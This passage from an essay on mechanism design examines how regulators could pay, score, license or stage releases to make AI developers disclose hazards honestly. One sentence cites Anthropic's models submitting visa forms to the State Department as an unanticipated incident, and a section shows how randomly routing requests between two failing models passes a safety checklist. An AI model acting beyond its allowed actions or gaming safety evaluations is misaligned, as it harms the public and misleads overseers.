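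Suppose three developers face the flaw described above. If the second has no evidence, it predicts a 0.3 chance that the third is H. The first developer's report changes this prediction to 0.6 if it reports H, or 0 if it reports L. An H developer that knew the second had no evidence would put the chance at 0.5, which is closer to 0.6. If the second does have evidence, the changed prediction is 1 after a report of H, or 0.6 after a report of L. An H developer that knew this would put the chance at 0.875, which is closer to 1. An H developer therefore reports H without needing to know what the second found. An L developer's beliefs are closer to the lower prediction in both cases.

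This version still assumes a common prior and allows only two possible answers. Schoenebeck and Yu give two other schemes that work with as few as three participants. The designer need not know the prior, and the prior need not treat the participants alike. The honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other, except those in which everyone consistently relabels the answers.

Dropping the common prior is harder, because a developer's prediction no longer reveals what it has found. A prediction of 0.3 could come from an L developer that starts from the prior in the first table, or from an H developer that had thought the chance of a widespread flaw was only 1 in 28. Asking both for their priors afterwards doesn't distinguish them, since one can report whatever the other would.

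Witkowski and Parkes's 2012 scheme solves this by asking each participant to forecast the chance that another participant's finding is H, once before it learns its own finding and once after. The designer infers H if the forecast rises and L if it falls. The scheme scores both forecasts with a proper scoring rule against the finding inferred for the other participant. A developer that starts from the first table forecasts 0.6, then moves to 0.8 if it finds evidence or 0.3 if it doesn't. One that starts from the low-hazard table forecasts 0.2, then moves to 0.6 or 0.1. The designer infers both developers' findings correctly, even though their priors differ and each may know nothing about the other's.

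A simpler variant asks only for H or L the second time, but then the designer must know a minimum amount by which findings change people's forecasts. These are the assumptions behind the main schemes:

| Scheme | Priors | Participants | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer prediction** | Shared, and known to the designer | At least 2 | Different findings imply different beliefs about others |
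| **Truth serum** | Shared, but the designer need not know it | Many | Interchangeable respondents, independent findings once the state is fixed |
| **Robust truth serum** | Shared, but the designer need not know it | At least 3 | Two possible answers |
| **Before-and-after forecasts** | May differ and stay private | At least 2 | Two possible answers, and a first forecast made before the finding |

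The last condition is hard to meet for AI hazards. If a developer already has evidence when it makes its first forecast, it can give its true estimate of 0.8, then lower it to 0.799 after the official test. The regulator infers L from the drop, and the lie costs the developer almost nothing. Witkowski and Parkes rule out opinion polls for this reason, since people usually have opinions before they are polled.

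A regulator could probably collect a genuine first forecast for a test it commissions, if it kept the test secret until it received the forecast. But developers test models throughout training, and would have a reason to try the official test privately before forecasting. A regulator also would not know to request a forecast of an incident that nobody anticipated, such as Anthropic's models submitting visa forms to the State Department.

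These schemes also guarantee honesty only if participants care about nothing but their scores. An H developer in the running example loses 10 by disclosing. To outweigh that loss without a separate fee for reporting H, the regulator would have to multiply the quadratic score by 40 under peer prediction and by about 104 under the robust truth serum with three developers.

Under before-and-after forecasts, the multiplier is 400. A developer that starts from the first table and plans to hide any evidence does best to forecast 0.675 instead of 0.6 before the test. If it then finds evidence, it gives a second forecast just below 0.675, so that the regulator infers L. This plan lowers its expected score by 0.015 and saves it 10 with probability 0.6. A flat fee of about 8.3 for each finding of H would reduce the multiplier to about 68, but a regulator that didn't know the table couldn't calculate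 either number. If developers learn nothing about their rivals from their own findings, no multiplier is large enough, by the earlier argument about independent findings.

### An insurance fee based on a survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using the truth serum to set a charge for dangerous AI development. He argues that some AI disasters would be too large for any company or private insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to be careful. The US government has long charged nuclear plants for indemnity against large accidents, but it calculated the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed amounts, so operators couldn't lower the fee by taking more care.

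Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, every developer that trains a model above a set level of computing power must pay a fee for each training run. The government estimates how much harm various disasters would do, and the estimates of how likely they are come from a survey. If the government valued the harm from a disaster at $100 billion and the survey estimate of its probability were 0.1% for a model of a given size, the fee for that disaster would be around $100 million. Trout recommends spending the revenue on safety research and using developers' contributions to guide where the public money goes.

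The government would run the survey regularly, perhaps yearly, and keep the fee scale fixed until the next one. A developer could train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the last survey. Respondents would include the developers, who know most about their own models but want low fees. Trout proposes three ways to deal with this conflict of interest. Independent experts would form the vast majority of respondents, so that everyone could expect most answers to be honest. The government could greatly increase the payouts for good scores. It could also leave a developer's answer out of the calculation of that developer's own fee.

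This method is attractive for disclosure because a developer would reveal what its private evidence implies about risk without handing over the evidence itself, which might help an attacker. Trout recognises that respondents could collude, and proposes fining those who do and rewarding whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from polling experts shortly before the survey. He cites experiments that agree with the theory but wants more.

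### Whether larger payouts overcome the motive to understate risk

In principle, payments can outweigh a developer's conflict of interest. Miller and colleagues prove that if participants' findings are informative about each other, a designer can scale up a scoring rule enough to outweigh a conflict of interest worth up to any fixed amount, so that honesty is the better choice. The payment needed depends on how informative the findings are.

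Suppose the fee in the large survey, with 100 respondents, is $1 billion times the share that answers H, so one answer moves the fee by $10 million. An H developer that answers L saves $10 million on its next training run, but its expected information score falls from 0.10 to −0.65. Answering honestly is therefore better for the developer if the government pays at least $13.4 million per point. At that rate, an honest H respondent gains $2.9 million if the flaw turns out to be widespread and loses $8.1 million if it is rare. A developer that plans five training runs before the next survey would save $50 million by answering L, so the rate must be about $67 million per point.

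These figures assume that the experts are as well informed as the developers. Independent experts haven't seen the developers' logs, so their answers may depend only weakly on whether a hazard exists. Suppose 60% of respondents would answer H if the flaw were real and 50% would if it weren't. Suppose also that the flaw is initially as likely to be real as not. A developer that knows from its logs that the flaw is real then gains only 0.20 points by answering H instead of L, so the rate must be about 49 to outweigh a saving of 10. If the developer's evidence is as weak as everyone else's, it gains 0.02 points and the rate must be about 493. At that rate, a respondent who honestly answered L would lose 57 million dollars if the flaw were real. The government could apply this rate only to developers, but an honest developer might still object to it.

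The truth serum rewards private knowledge only to the extent that other respondents' answers also reflect it. If the experts' answers don't depend on the hazard, a developer that has found the hazard gains nothing by revealing it, whatever the rate. Trout's expert majority makes honest answers more believable, but it weakens the reward for disclosing evidence that only a developer has.

Public information reduces the reward too. Prelec identified this problem, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training language models, restates it. If everyone already knew that 60% would answer H, all respondents would predict 60%, and both answers would score zero. Trout's ban on private polls solves part of this problem. But the fee scale reveals roughly what respondents answered in the previous survey, so the beliefs that determine the scores would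 become less private each year.

Leaving a developer's answer out of its own fee removes the saving of 10 without ever larger payments, but the answer still affects rivals' fees. Suppose there are ten developers, and each values a cost of 10 to a rival as a gain of 1 to itself. By answering H, a developer raises nine rivals' fees and gains 9. An L developer now has a reason to exaggerate, and in the original, well-informed survey the government must pay about 12.9 per point to prevent this. Trout counts this rivalry as an advantage because it tempts developers to break any agreement to keep fees low by understating risk. It does make such an agreement less stable, but the developers who break it may overstate the risk instead of reporting it honestly. The exclusion also leaves in place motives unrelated to fees, such as avoiding the restrictions that might follow if the survey alarmed the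 government.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) instead recommends a narrow insurance mandate that would lead to a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. No developer could satisfy the mandate with an insurer that it alone owned. By then Trout worked for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the research. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a larger role for the government, with Congress preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb.

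An insurer can require a developer to open its logs before setting a premium, and can refuse a claim if the developer broke the terms of its policy. It has reason to do both because it pays when something goes wrong. Insurance doesn't help with disasters too large for any insurer to survive, which were the reason for the survey. For smaller disasters, the premium can depend on what inspectors find and on what later happens, so the insurer has much less need to ask developers what they expect each other to answer.

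## The case for tying payments to tests and outcomes

A regulator, like an insurer, can tie its payments to inspections and later events. No fixed payment for reports alone could satisfy both types of developer under every belief. If the payment depends on what an inspection finds, the same promise can be worth 10 to an H developer and 4 to an L developer, and neither has to consider its rival.

### Paying for reports that survive an inspection

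In the running example, the regulator inspects every developer that reports H, but so far it has ignored the result when paying. Suppose it still offers 10 for a report of H, but withholds the money if the inspection exposes a false alarm. An honest H developer breaks even, as before. If the inspection exposes false alarms with probability $a$, an L developer that raises one expects to gain

$$10(1-a) - 4$$

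This is zero or less when $a$ is at least 0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on the rival's report, so honesty is best whatever a developer believes about its rival and whatever the rival does. Developers no longer gain by agreeing to report H together, which defeated the 13-or-nothing scheme. If inspections never reject a true report, no honest developer loses money. The regulator spends 12 on average, the same as the benchmark, plus the cost of making the inspections good enough.

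A fine for exposed false alarms lowers the 0.6. With a fine of $F$, an L developer expects $10(1-a) - aF - 4$, so honesty requires

$$a \ge \frac{6}{10+F}$$

| Fine for an exposed false alarm | Probability of exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 110 | 0.05 |

The fine can also grow with the payment. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) allows penalties with a fixed part and a part proportional to the payment, and lets the audit probability vary with the report. A regulator that can't impose fines can instead pay every participating developer a bonus and take it back from those it catches. A bonus of 10 lowers the required probability to 0.3, just as a fine of 10 does, but adds 20 to the regulator's spending on the pair.

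Larger payments require better inspections. If some H developers lose 15 by reporting, the regulator must offer 15. Without a fine, it must then expose false alarms with probability 11/15, or about 0.73.

The same formula appears in a more general problem. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores on a home exam, and a teacher who can retest some of them. Their scheme gives everyone a grade of at least $\gamma$, and retests a student who reports a higher score $t$ with probability

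$$\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is the largest penalty allowed. Setting $t = 10$, $\gamma = 4$ and $\xi = F$ gives the two developers' condition. Meir and his co-authors prove that these schemes make the best possible trade-off between retesting fewer students and giving more accurate grades, provided that honesty must be a dominant strategy and honest students must never lose. With the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, a teacher who could only cancel a cheat's grade would need to retest 20% of students to keep the average overstatement below 5% of the grade. The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution to keep students honest, only to predict how many retests there will be.

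That result assumes perfect retests. Suppose instead that an inspection wrongly rejects one true report in ten. The regulator must then raise the payment to 11.1 so that H developers still break even on average, and must catch at least 64% of false alarms. An honest developer whose report is wrongly rejected loses the full 10. Adding a fine of 10 lowers the required catch rate to 37% but raises that developer's loss to 20. Meir and colleagues have the same problem with noisy retests, and can promise honest students only that they won't lose on average.

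Errors are likely because the regulator pays for evidence, and sound evidence can point to a hazard that does not exist. If the regulator pays only when it confirms the hazard, it punishes developers for reporting early. It could instead pay unless it finds that the report had no reasonable basis, but then it would catch fewer false alarms.

Developers' beliefs about the chance of exposure still matter. An L developer that puts this chance at 0.5 expects to gain 1 from a false alarm, even if the true chance is 0.6. The regulator can publish how often it inspects, but a developer may know best how well it could make a weak test result look convincing. A fine allows for some error in developers' beliefs. If the true chance is 0.6 and the fine is 10, an L developer has to believe the chance is below 0.3 before a false alarm looks worthwhile.

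The regulator can also lower the H developer's cost of 10 instead of paying for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce or remove penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These safe harbours exclude certain serious cases and cases of bad faith. Excluding bad faith works much like withholding the payment for a false alarm. Excluding serious cases is riskier, because a developer with evidence of a grave hazard may have the most to lose by reporting it.

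### Scoring a forecast against the event

Some evidence is too ambiguous for an inspector to call a report true or false. The regulator could instead ask the developer how likely an accident is and pay it according to how well the forecast matches what happens. This doesn't require a report from another participant, as peer prediction does. Under the quadratic rule, a developer that believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$ still loses $(p-q)^2$ on average compared with stating $q$, so it does best by reporting honestly.

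Under any proper scoring rule, a forecast fixes one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so the expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's probability for the event. The lines for all possible forecasts touch a convex curve from below. At any probability, the highest line is the one that touches the curve there, and the forecaster gets that line by reporting honestly.

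This works well when the event is common and the forecaster will be around to collect, but AI disasters would ideally be very rare. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but can avoid restrictions costing $10 million by saying 0.1%. Under the quadratic rule, the lie lowers its expected score by only 0.009² = 0.000081, so the regulator has to pay about $123 billion per point to offset the gain from lying. An honest developer then receives about $2.2 billion more than a liar if the disaster happens, and $12 million less if it doesn't. The $2.2 billion difference comes due just after a catastrophe, when the company may be bankrupt and the government may need its money for other things. A developer that doubts it will ever see that money has little reason to be honest, because honesty costs it $12 million on top of the restrictions.

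*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that forecasting metrics in general penalise forecasters too little for ignoring extreme risks. It also notes that forecasting competitions refine answers to questions someone has already thought to ask. A regulator therefore can't score forecasts of accidents it hasn't imagined.

Accidents also have no scheduled date. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines how this affects scoring rules when forecasters prefer to be paid sooner. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an accident within five years at 20%, expects any accident to come almost at once, and discounts future money by 10% a year. If the regulator pays as soon as it knows the outcome, the developer waits five years for payment if there is no accident, so it does best by forecasting about 29%. Paying everyone on the same date removes this incentive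 to overstate the risk, but every developer then has to wait.

Reviewing forecasts only after something has gone wrong gives extreme outcomes extra weight, and the same work cites a proof that this always distorts the best forecast. In the simplest case, a developer that expects to be scored only after an accident does best by always predicting an accident with certainty.

### When the forecast has consequences

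Scoring rules assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park. A forecaster related to the owner of the indoor venue would overstate the chance of rain to get the ceremony moved there.

Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*. The mayor works out what the forecaster gains or loses from each decision, and sets a payment that offsets this and adds a proper score. For the two developers, a regulator that imposed restrictions would refund 10 if the hazard turned out to be real and 4 if it didn't, and pay the score on top.

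The regulator therefore has to know the developer's costs. If it refunds 10 when the true cost is 12, a developer just above the threshold for restrictions gains 2 by forecasting just below it. With a quadratic score multiplied by 200, this gain exceeds the expected loss in score for any developer within 0.1 of the threshold. Boutilier proves that honesty can't be guaranteed in such cases, but that bounds on the decision maker's uncertainty limit how far an expert will misreport. A designer can tighten the limit by making the score steeper near the threshold, where a misreport can change the decision.

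The forecast can also change the chance of an accident. Suppose that chance is 30% if nobody takes precautions, and precautions reduce it by a share equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of $p$ leaves a chance of $0.3(1-p)$. The honest forecast is about 23%, because forecasting 23% leaves a 23% chance. But the developer gets its best expected quadratic score by forecasting 28%, which lowers the actual chance to 22%. The forecast is then slightly inaccurate, but the score improves overall because a less likely accident is easier to predict.

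A developer that overstates a risk in this way may do no harm, but scoring rules can also reward making bad outcomes more certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling. An accurate forecast of 90% earns the same quadratic score as an accurate forecast of 10%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the bank's survival.

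*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast under any strictly proper rule can differ from the honest one, even if exactly one honest forecast exists. In the paper's simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Even that fails with three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

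When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, there may be no honest forecast to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds one half. A wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the wave, and any lower forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can still be truthful by giving a separate forecast for each policy.

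For an AI hazard, a regulator could likewise ask for forecasts of how likely an accident is with and without restrictions. But it would see what happens under only one policy, and the forecasts help determine which one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still fail in general, even when the correct forecasts exist. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes an earlier solution in which the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. A regulator would then occasionally have to leave a reported hazard unrestricted to score the forecasts, which few regulators would or should agree to do.

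### Licences that depend on test results

A test avoids much of this trouble because its result arrives quickly and before the regulator acts. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows when payments tied to tests can perfectly separate compliant models from non-compliant ones. A company pays a fee $C$ to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the company may earn, between 0 and a cap $R$, depending on the test evidence $z$. The company's type is the probability distribution $P$ of its model's test evidence, which the company knows better than the regulator does.

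The menu has to meet two conditions. *Obedience* means that a company with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover its fee under any licence $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(z)] \le C \quad \text{for every licence } \pi$$

*Feasibility* means that at least one licence has an expected value above $C$ for a company with a compliant model. If the menu meets both conditions, companies sort themselves, and a company that stays out reveals that it doesn't expect its model to pass.

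In the simplest case, a licence pays $R$ for passing a test and nothing for failing. If $R$ is set at a cap of 250 and the fee is 15, non-compliant companies stay out when their models have at most a 6% chance of passing, since 6% of 250 is 15. A compliant company whose model passes 90% of the time expects a payment of 225, before subtracting the fee. It still fails and loses its fee one time in ten, so the scheme protects compliant companies only on average. A very strict test can also keep compliant companies out, because their chance of passing may fall below 6%.

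The main theorem is that a menu can meet both conditions if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Statisticians call such a set a *credal set*. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a borderline model counts as non-compliant. Convex means a random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

The first half of the proof shows that the distributions a menu keeps out form a closed convex set. If a company answers half of the test questions with one model and half with another, the expected value of any licence is the average of its values for the two models. So if no licence is worth more than the fee for either model, none is for the mixture, which makes the set convex. It is closed because the condition allows equality. For the second half, a flat boundary separates each compliant distribution from the credal set, just as one separated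 beliefs in Crémer and McLean's bets. The regulator scales and shifts the resulting bet until all payments lie between 0 and $R$ and the highest expected payment for any non-compliant model is exactly $C$. The compliant model is on the other side of the boundary, so its expected payment is more than $C$.

Under this approach, a company bets on its own test results, so it doesn't need beliefs about its rivals. The approach works only if the company knows how its model will perform and the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.

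### How two failing models can pass

The theorem is a problem for checklists. Suppose a checklist requires a model to handle more than 80% of cybersecurity tests and more than 80% of biology tests safely. Model A scores 100% on cybersecurity and 70% on biology, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, scores 85% on both subjects and passes without improving either model.

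The regulator can't stop this by adjusting the payments. Any licence that is profitable for the mixture must be profitable for A or B, because its value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. If the regulator keeps out A and B, it also keeps out the mixture and any single model that scores 85% on both subjects, since that model's test results look the same as the mixture's.

Checklists tend to have this flaw because a model is non-compliant if it fails any item. The non-compliant set is therefore the union of the sets of models that fail each item, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Rules about a model's worst performance on any group of people or tasks have the same flaw, but a minimum average score doesn't.

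A cautious regulator can also treat every mixture of failing models as non-compliant. In this example, that is the same as requiring an average above 90% across the two subjects. Since no score can exceed 100%, a model that meets this requirement must score above 80% on both. The rule excludes every failing model, but it also excludes a compliant model that scores 89% on both subjects. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse may prefer that to admitting A or B.

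Three experiments illustrate the theory. In the first, the regulator prohibits three distributions over three outcomes: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A company that mixes them equally produces each outcome a third of the time. This company gets a profitable licence if the regulator tests only against the three separate distributions, but not if it tests against all their mixtures.

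The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. An ordinary classifier often relies on the background, which the rule prohibits, but one trained to do well on its worst group relies on it less. The licence starts at the fee, then grows with each result that the company's declared distribution predicts better than the closest prohibited distribution does, and shrinks with each result it predicts worse. The larger the gap, the larger the change. When 300 samples were used to find the closest prohibited distribution, the compliant company's licence grew to the cap of 250, and the other company never recovered its fee of 15. Nearly all of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

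In the third experiment, simulated companies had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions below 0.6. Instead of listing the unfair distributions, the regulator let companies bet on their own results with a statistic that tends to overstate the gap. Companies entered only if their gap was about 0.45 or less. The screen therefore kept out companies that broke the rule, but also some that met it, such as those with a gap of 0.5.

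In these experiments, the licences behaved as the theorem predicts on small, well-defined problems. Dangerous capabilities are harder to sample, and the researchers themselves chose a convex prohibited set for Waterbirds. The tests also miss any hazard that appears only in a developer's logs, so licences can't replace payments for reporting it.

### Paying according to what the data later show

Developers may disagree about what a regulator should do as well as about the facts. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, study participants who have private information about both. Applied to disclosure, their main example could describe two developers and a regulator that chooses how strict a shared safety rule should be. Call the strictness $x$ and the hazard's true severity $\omega$. Each developer has private evidence about $\omega$ and a private taste $\theta_i$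 for stricter or looser rules, and its payoff is

$$-(x-\theta_i-\omega)^2$$

The choice that maximises the developers' combined payoff is the average of their tastes plus the best estimate of $\omega$ from all the evidence.

Payments based on reports alone can't make honesty ex post incentive compatible here, because a developer that wants looser rules can always present its preference as good news about the hazard. A payment rule would have to meet two incompatible conditions. The payment must respond to the reported taste in a way that doesn't depend on the developer's own evidence, to keep the developer from exaggerating its taste. But that response must change with the evidence to keep the developer from exaggerating its evidence.

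Later data remove the conflict. The regulator chooses $x$ from the reports, waits for an estimate $\hat\omega$ of the true severity, and then pays developer $i$

$$h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x, \hat\omega, \theta_j)$$

where $u_j$ is the payoff of participant $j$, and $h_i$ is any amount that doesn't depend on developer $i$'s own report. Together with its own payoff, each developer now receives the combined payoff of everyone, apart from $h_i$. It can't do better than give the regulator the information needed to maximise that total.

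In one version of this scheme, a developer's expected payment is the square of how far its evidence moves the estimate of severity, minus a quarter of the squared difference between its taste and the other developer's. If its evidence moves the estimate from 3 to 7, it expects 16 for the information. If the two developers' tastes differ by 2, it pays 1 for pulling the rule in its own direction, which leaves 15. A developer can therefore earn money from a useful warning even when it also wants to influence the rule.

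Under the scheme, a developer gains nothing by lying if the regulator eventually observes the true severity, or if the regulator has an unbiased estimate of it and payoffs are linear in the severity. Otherwise, under mild smoothness conditions, the most a developer could gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. If later data come from the participants, the regulator should leave out a developer's own data when it calculates that developer's payment.

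Prediction is easier in online advertising, an application Bergemann and colleagues consider, because clicks quickly show how attractive an advertisement was. Evidence about an AI catastrophe accumulates slowly if regulation succeeds, and restrictions may keep the regulator from ever learning how severe the hazard was. The regulator would also have to count the public as a participant, so each developer's payment would include the public's losses, which in a catastrophe could far exceed what the developer could pay.

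Tying payments to realised data still requires part of the common prior assumption. Once the regulator has chosen $x$, it can calculate the payments without knowing anyone's beliefs, including developers' beliefs about their rivals. But to choose $x$, it must know what the developers' findings imply about the severity, and the model assumes that everyone agrees on this. If a developer thinks its finding implies a severity of 7 and the regulator thinks it implies 5, the developer does best to exaggerate until the regulator's estimate reaches 7.

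### Paying for verified safety milestones

A regulator can test developers' progress on safety as well as their reports. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the EU set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. One milestone might be a given level of factual accuracy when users ask for accuracy. The scheme resembles advance commitments to buy vaccines, which pay for a result and let companies decide how to achieve it.

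The measure has to stay accurate even when developers optimise for it. If testers counted forbidden words, developers could remove the words and leave the dangerous content. Rehse and colleagues therefore recommend red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave while others check the results. They also recommend measuring general performance, because a model that generates nothing is safe but useless.

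One proposal for setting the size of a reward is to survey a random group of registered developers about the smallest reward that would motivate them. The survey also asks what each developer would pay for specialised computer chips. Each developer is then offered chips at the price named by another developer who gave a similar answer about the reward. A developer that exaggerates the reward it needs is likely to be offered chips at too high a price.

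The method assumes that developers who need larger rewards also value chips more, and that participants expect this of each other. The second assumption is about beliefs, and payments for verified results otherwise avoid such assumptions. A developer may also get cheaper chips by understating its answer, so the survey seems better at preventing exaggeration than understatement. Rehse and colleagues accept that developers might collude or misunderstand the scheme, but argue that a rough estimate is good enough.

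Milestone payments reward developers for making models safer, which may matter more in the long run than paying them to report hazards. But a developer close to earning one has a reason to keep quiet about any failure that the red team hasn't found. A regulator that used milestones would still need to pay for reports of such failures, and pay enough to cover the reward that an honest developer might lose by reporting.

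## The case for staged release and mandatory reporting instead of payments

A regulator could limit how many people use a new model until more is known about it, and require developers by law to report what they find instead of paying them for honest reports. Supporters of this approach argue against payments when developers and the public sincerely disagree about the danger, because the right payment then depends on beliefs the regulator can't observe.

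### A developer that worries less than the public

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study one developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its product will do to people who don't use it. Neither side would change its mind if it learned what the other believes, so they have no common prior. The regulator shares society's belief and can't observe the developer's.

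The model has two periods. In the first, the developer sells to $\mu_1$ of the $N$ people in the population. This produces public information about the harm with probability $(\mu_1/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is the number of users at which this probability reaches 1. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the first few users raise the probability the most. In the second period, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product.

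A case with invented numbers shows what is at stake. There are 100 people, the product is worth 10 to each user, and the developer charges 10. Each user causes other people a total harm of either 2 or 28. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects a harm of 15 and a net loss of 5 for every user. But if the harm turns out to be 2, selling to everyone in the second period brings a gain of 800. Suppose that the periods count equally, that $\mu_1$ users reveal the harm with probability $\sqrt{\mu_1/100}$, and that the product comes off the market if nobody learns anything. The expected benefit of a test is then

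$$-5\mu_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 800 \times \sqrt{\mu_1/100} = -5\mu_1 + 40\sqrt{\mu_1}$$

This is highest at 16 users. A test of that size costs 80, has a 40% chance of revealing the harm, and brings an expected gain of 160, which leaves 80. The general formula, for tests smaller than $\kappa$, is

$$\mu_1 = \kappa\left[\alpha\Lambda\frac{N}{\kappa}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the expected future gain per person from learning the harm, divided by the expected loss per test user. Here it is 4/5 when the two periods count equally.

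In the 2025 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that the developer suffers from the harm as much as any household. The 2026 version also allows for a developer that doesn't suffer at all, which is the case used here. Without regulation, that developer sells to all 100 people immediately and keeps selling even if the harm is 28.

### Why taxes on harm miss the target

Economists' usual remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer shared society's belief, a tax on the harm that actually occurs would lead it to choose the 16-user test voluntarily.

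Suppose instead that the developer puts the chance of the high harm at only 10%. It expects a bill of 4.6 per user and a profit of 5.4, so it sells to everyone at once. By society's estimate, that loses 500 in the first period, and what everyone learns is worth only 400. Even a smaller disagreement matters, since a developer that puts the chance of the high harm at 45%, compared with society's 50%, would test on 35 people instead of 16.

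The regulator could avoid this by taxing the harm it expects, which is 15 per user before the test. The optimistic developer now loses 5 on each test user, just as society does. But it still thinks there is a 90% chance of good news, so it overvalues the information and tests on 52 people. This is better than immediate release, but society's expected benefit is only 29 instead of 80.

A further charge could correct for the developer's optimism. For a 16-user test it would come to 128, while a developer that shared society's belief would owe nothing extra. But if the regulator set the charge by asking developers what they believe, every developer would claim to be as worried as the regulator. Raising the tax for everyone to 19 per test user would persuade the optimistic developer to stop at 16, but a developer that shared society's belief would then test on only 5. Guerreiro and colleagues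 show that the best uniform tax rate reflects an average of the beliefs developers might hold, so it generally leads to tests of the wrong size.

### A limit that works without knowing beliefs

Under the proposed solution, the regulator sets the number of users directly. In the first stage, it either allows full release or limits the developer to a test of a stated size. In the second, it uses the results to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. In the example, the regulator sets the limit at 16. The developer earns 10 from each user, so it sells to all 16 whether it thinks the chance of the high harm is 10% or 45%.

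A limit on the number of users in a test works because every developer in the model would choose a test at least as large as the regulator wants. Developers ignore most of the harm to others, and the model assumes that none is more worried than society. The limit therefore holds them all to the same number of users, and the regulator can calculate that number from its own belief alone.

Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax would have the same effect as the limit if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number and added a charge for the value of what the developer learned. Taxes fail when they let the developer weigh a price against its own estimate of the danger.

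A limit on users also works when the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a company is charged for realised harm but can never owe more than its revenue, which is 10 per user. Even a developer that shares society's belief then expects to pay only 6 per user on average, so without a limit it releases the product to everyone.

The result depends on being able to undo a release. If a release is permanent, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy, there is no second stage and the regulator can only allow the product or forbid it. The analysis also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but a single user might be enough for a biological attack.

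Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. But Anthropic chose those limits itself, and the argument for regulation is that an optimistic developer will set them too loosely.

### Whose optimum it is

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the two-stage rule reaches the social optimum, but they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. In the example, the regulator values the 16-user test at 80 and immediate release at −100. The developer that puts the chance of the high harm at 10% would estimate the total benefit of the test at 374 and of immediate release at 1,260. If the developer is right, the rule loses most of the product's value, partly because the test has a 60% chance of revealing nothing, after which the regulator withdraws the product.

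A good reason to prefer the regulator's belief is that other people bear the harm and the developer profits from discounting it. But this is a judgement about who should decide, and the theorem doesn't show that the regulator's estimate is any better. The model also assumes that every household shares the regulator's belief, which isn't true of the real public.

The rule also doesn't make anyone disclose what they already know. In the model, people have private opinions about the harm but no private evidence, and everybody sees the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to extract hidden information from a better-informed developer. Suppose internal tests have already shown the developer that the harm is 28. It can say nothing, sell to 16 people and let the public lose 288. Under full release, the public would lose 1,800 in the first period, so a staged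 release limits the damage from silence, but an honest report would have prevented all of it.

### What developers must report by law

Governments have so far tried to get this private evidence by requiring developers to report it. By late 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
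|---|---|---|---|
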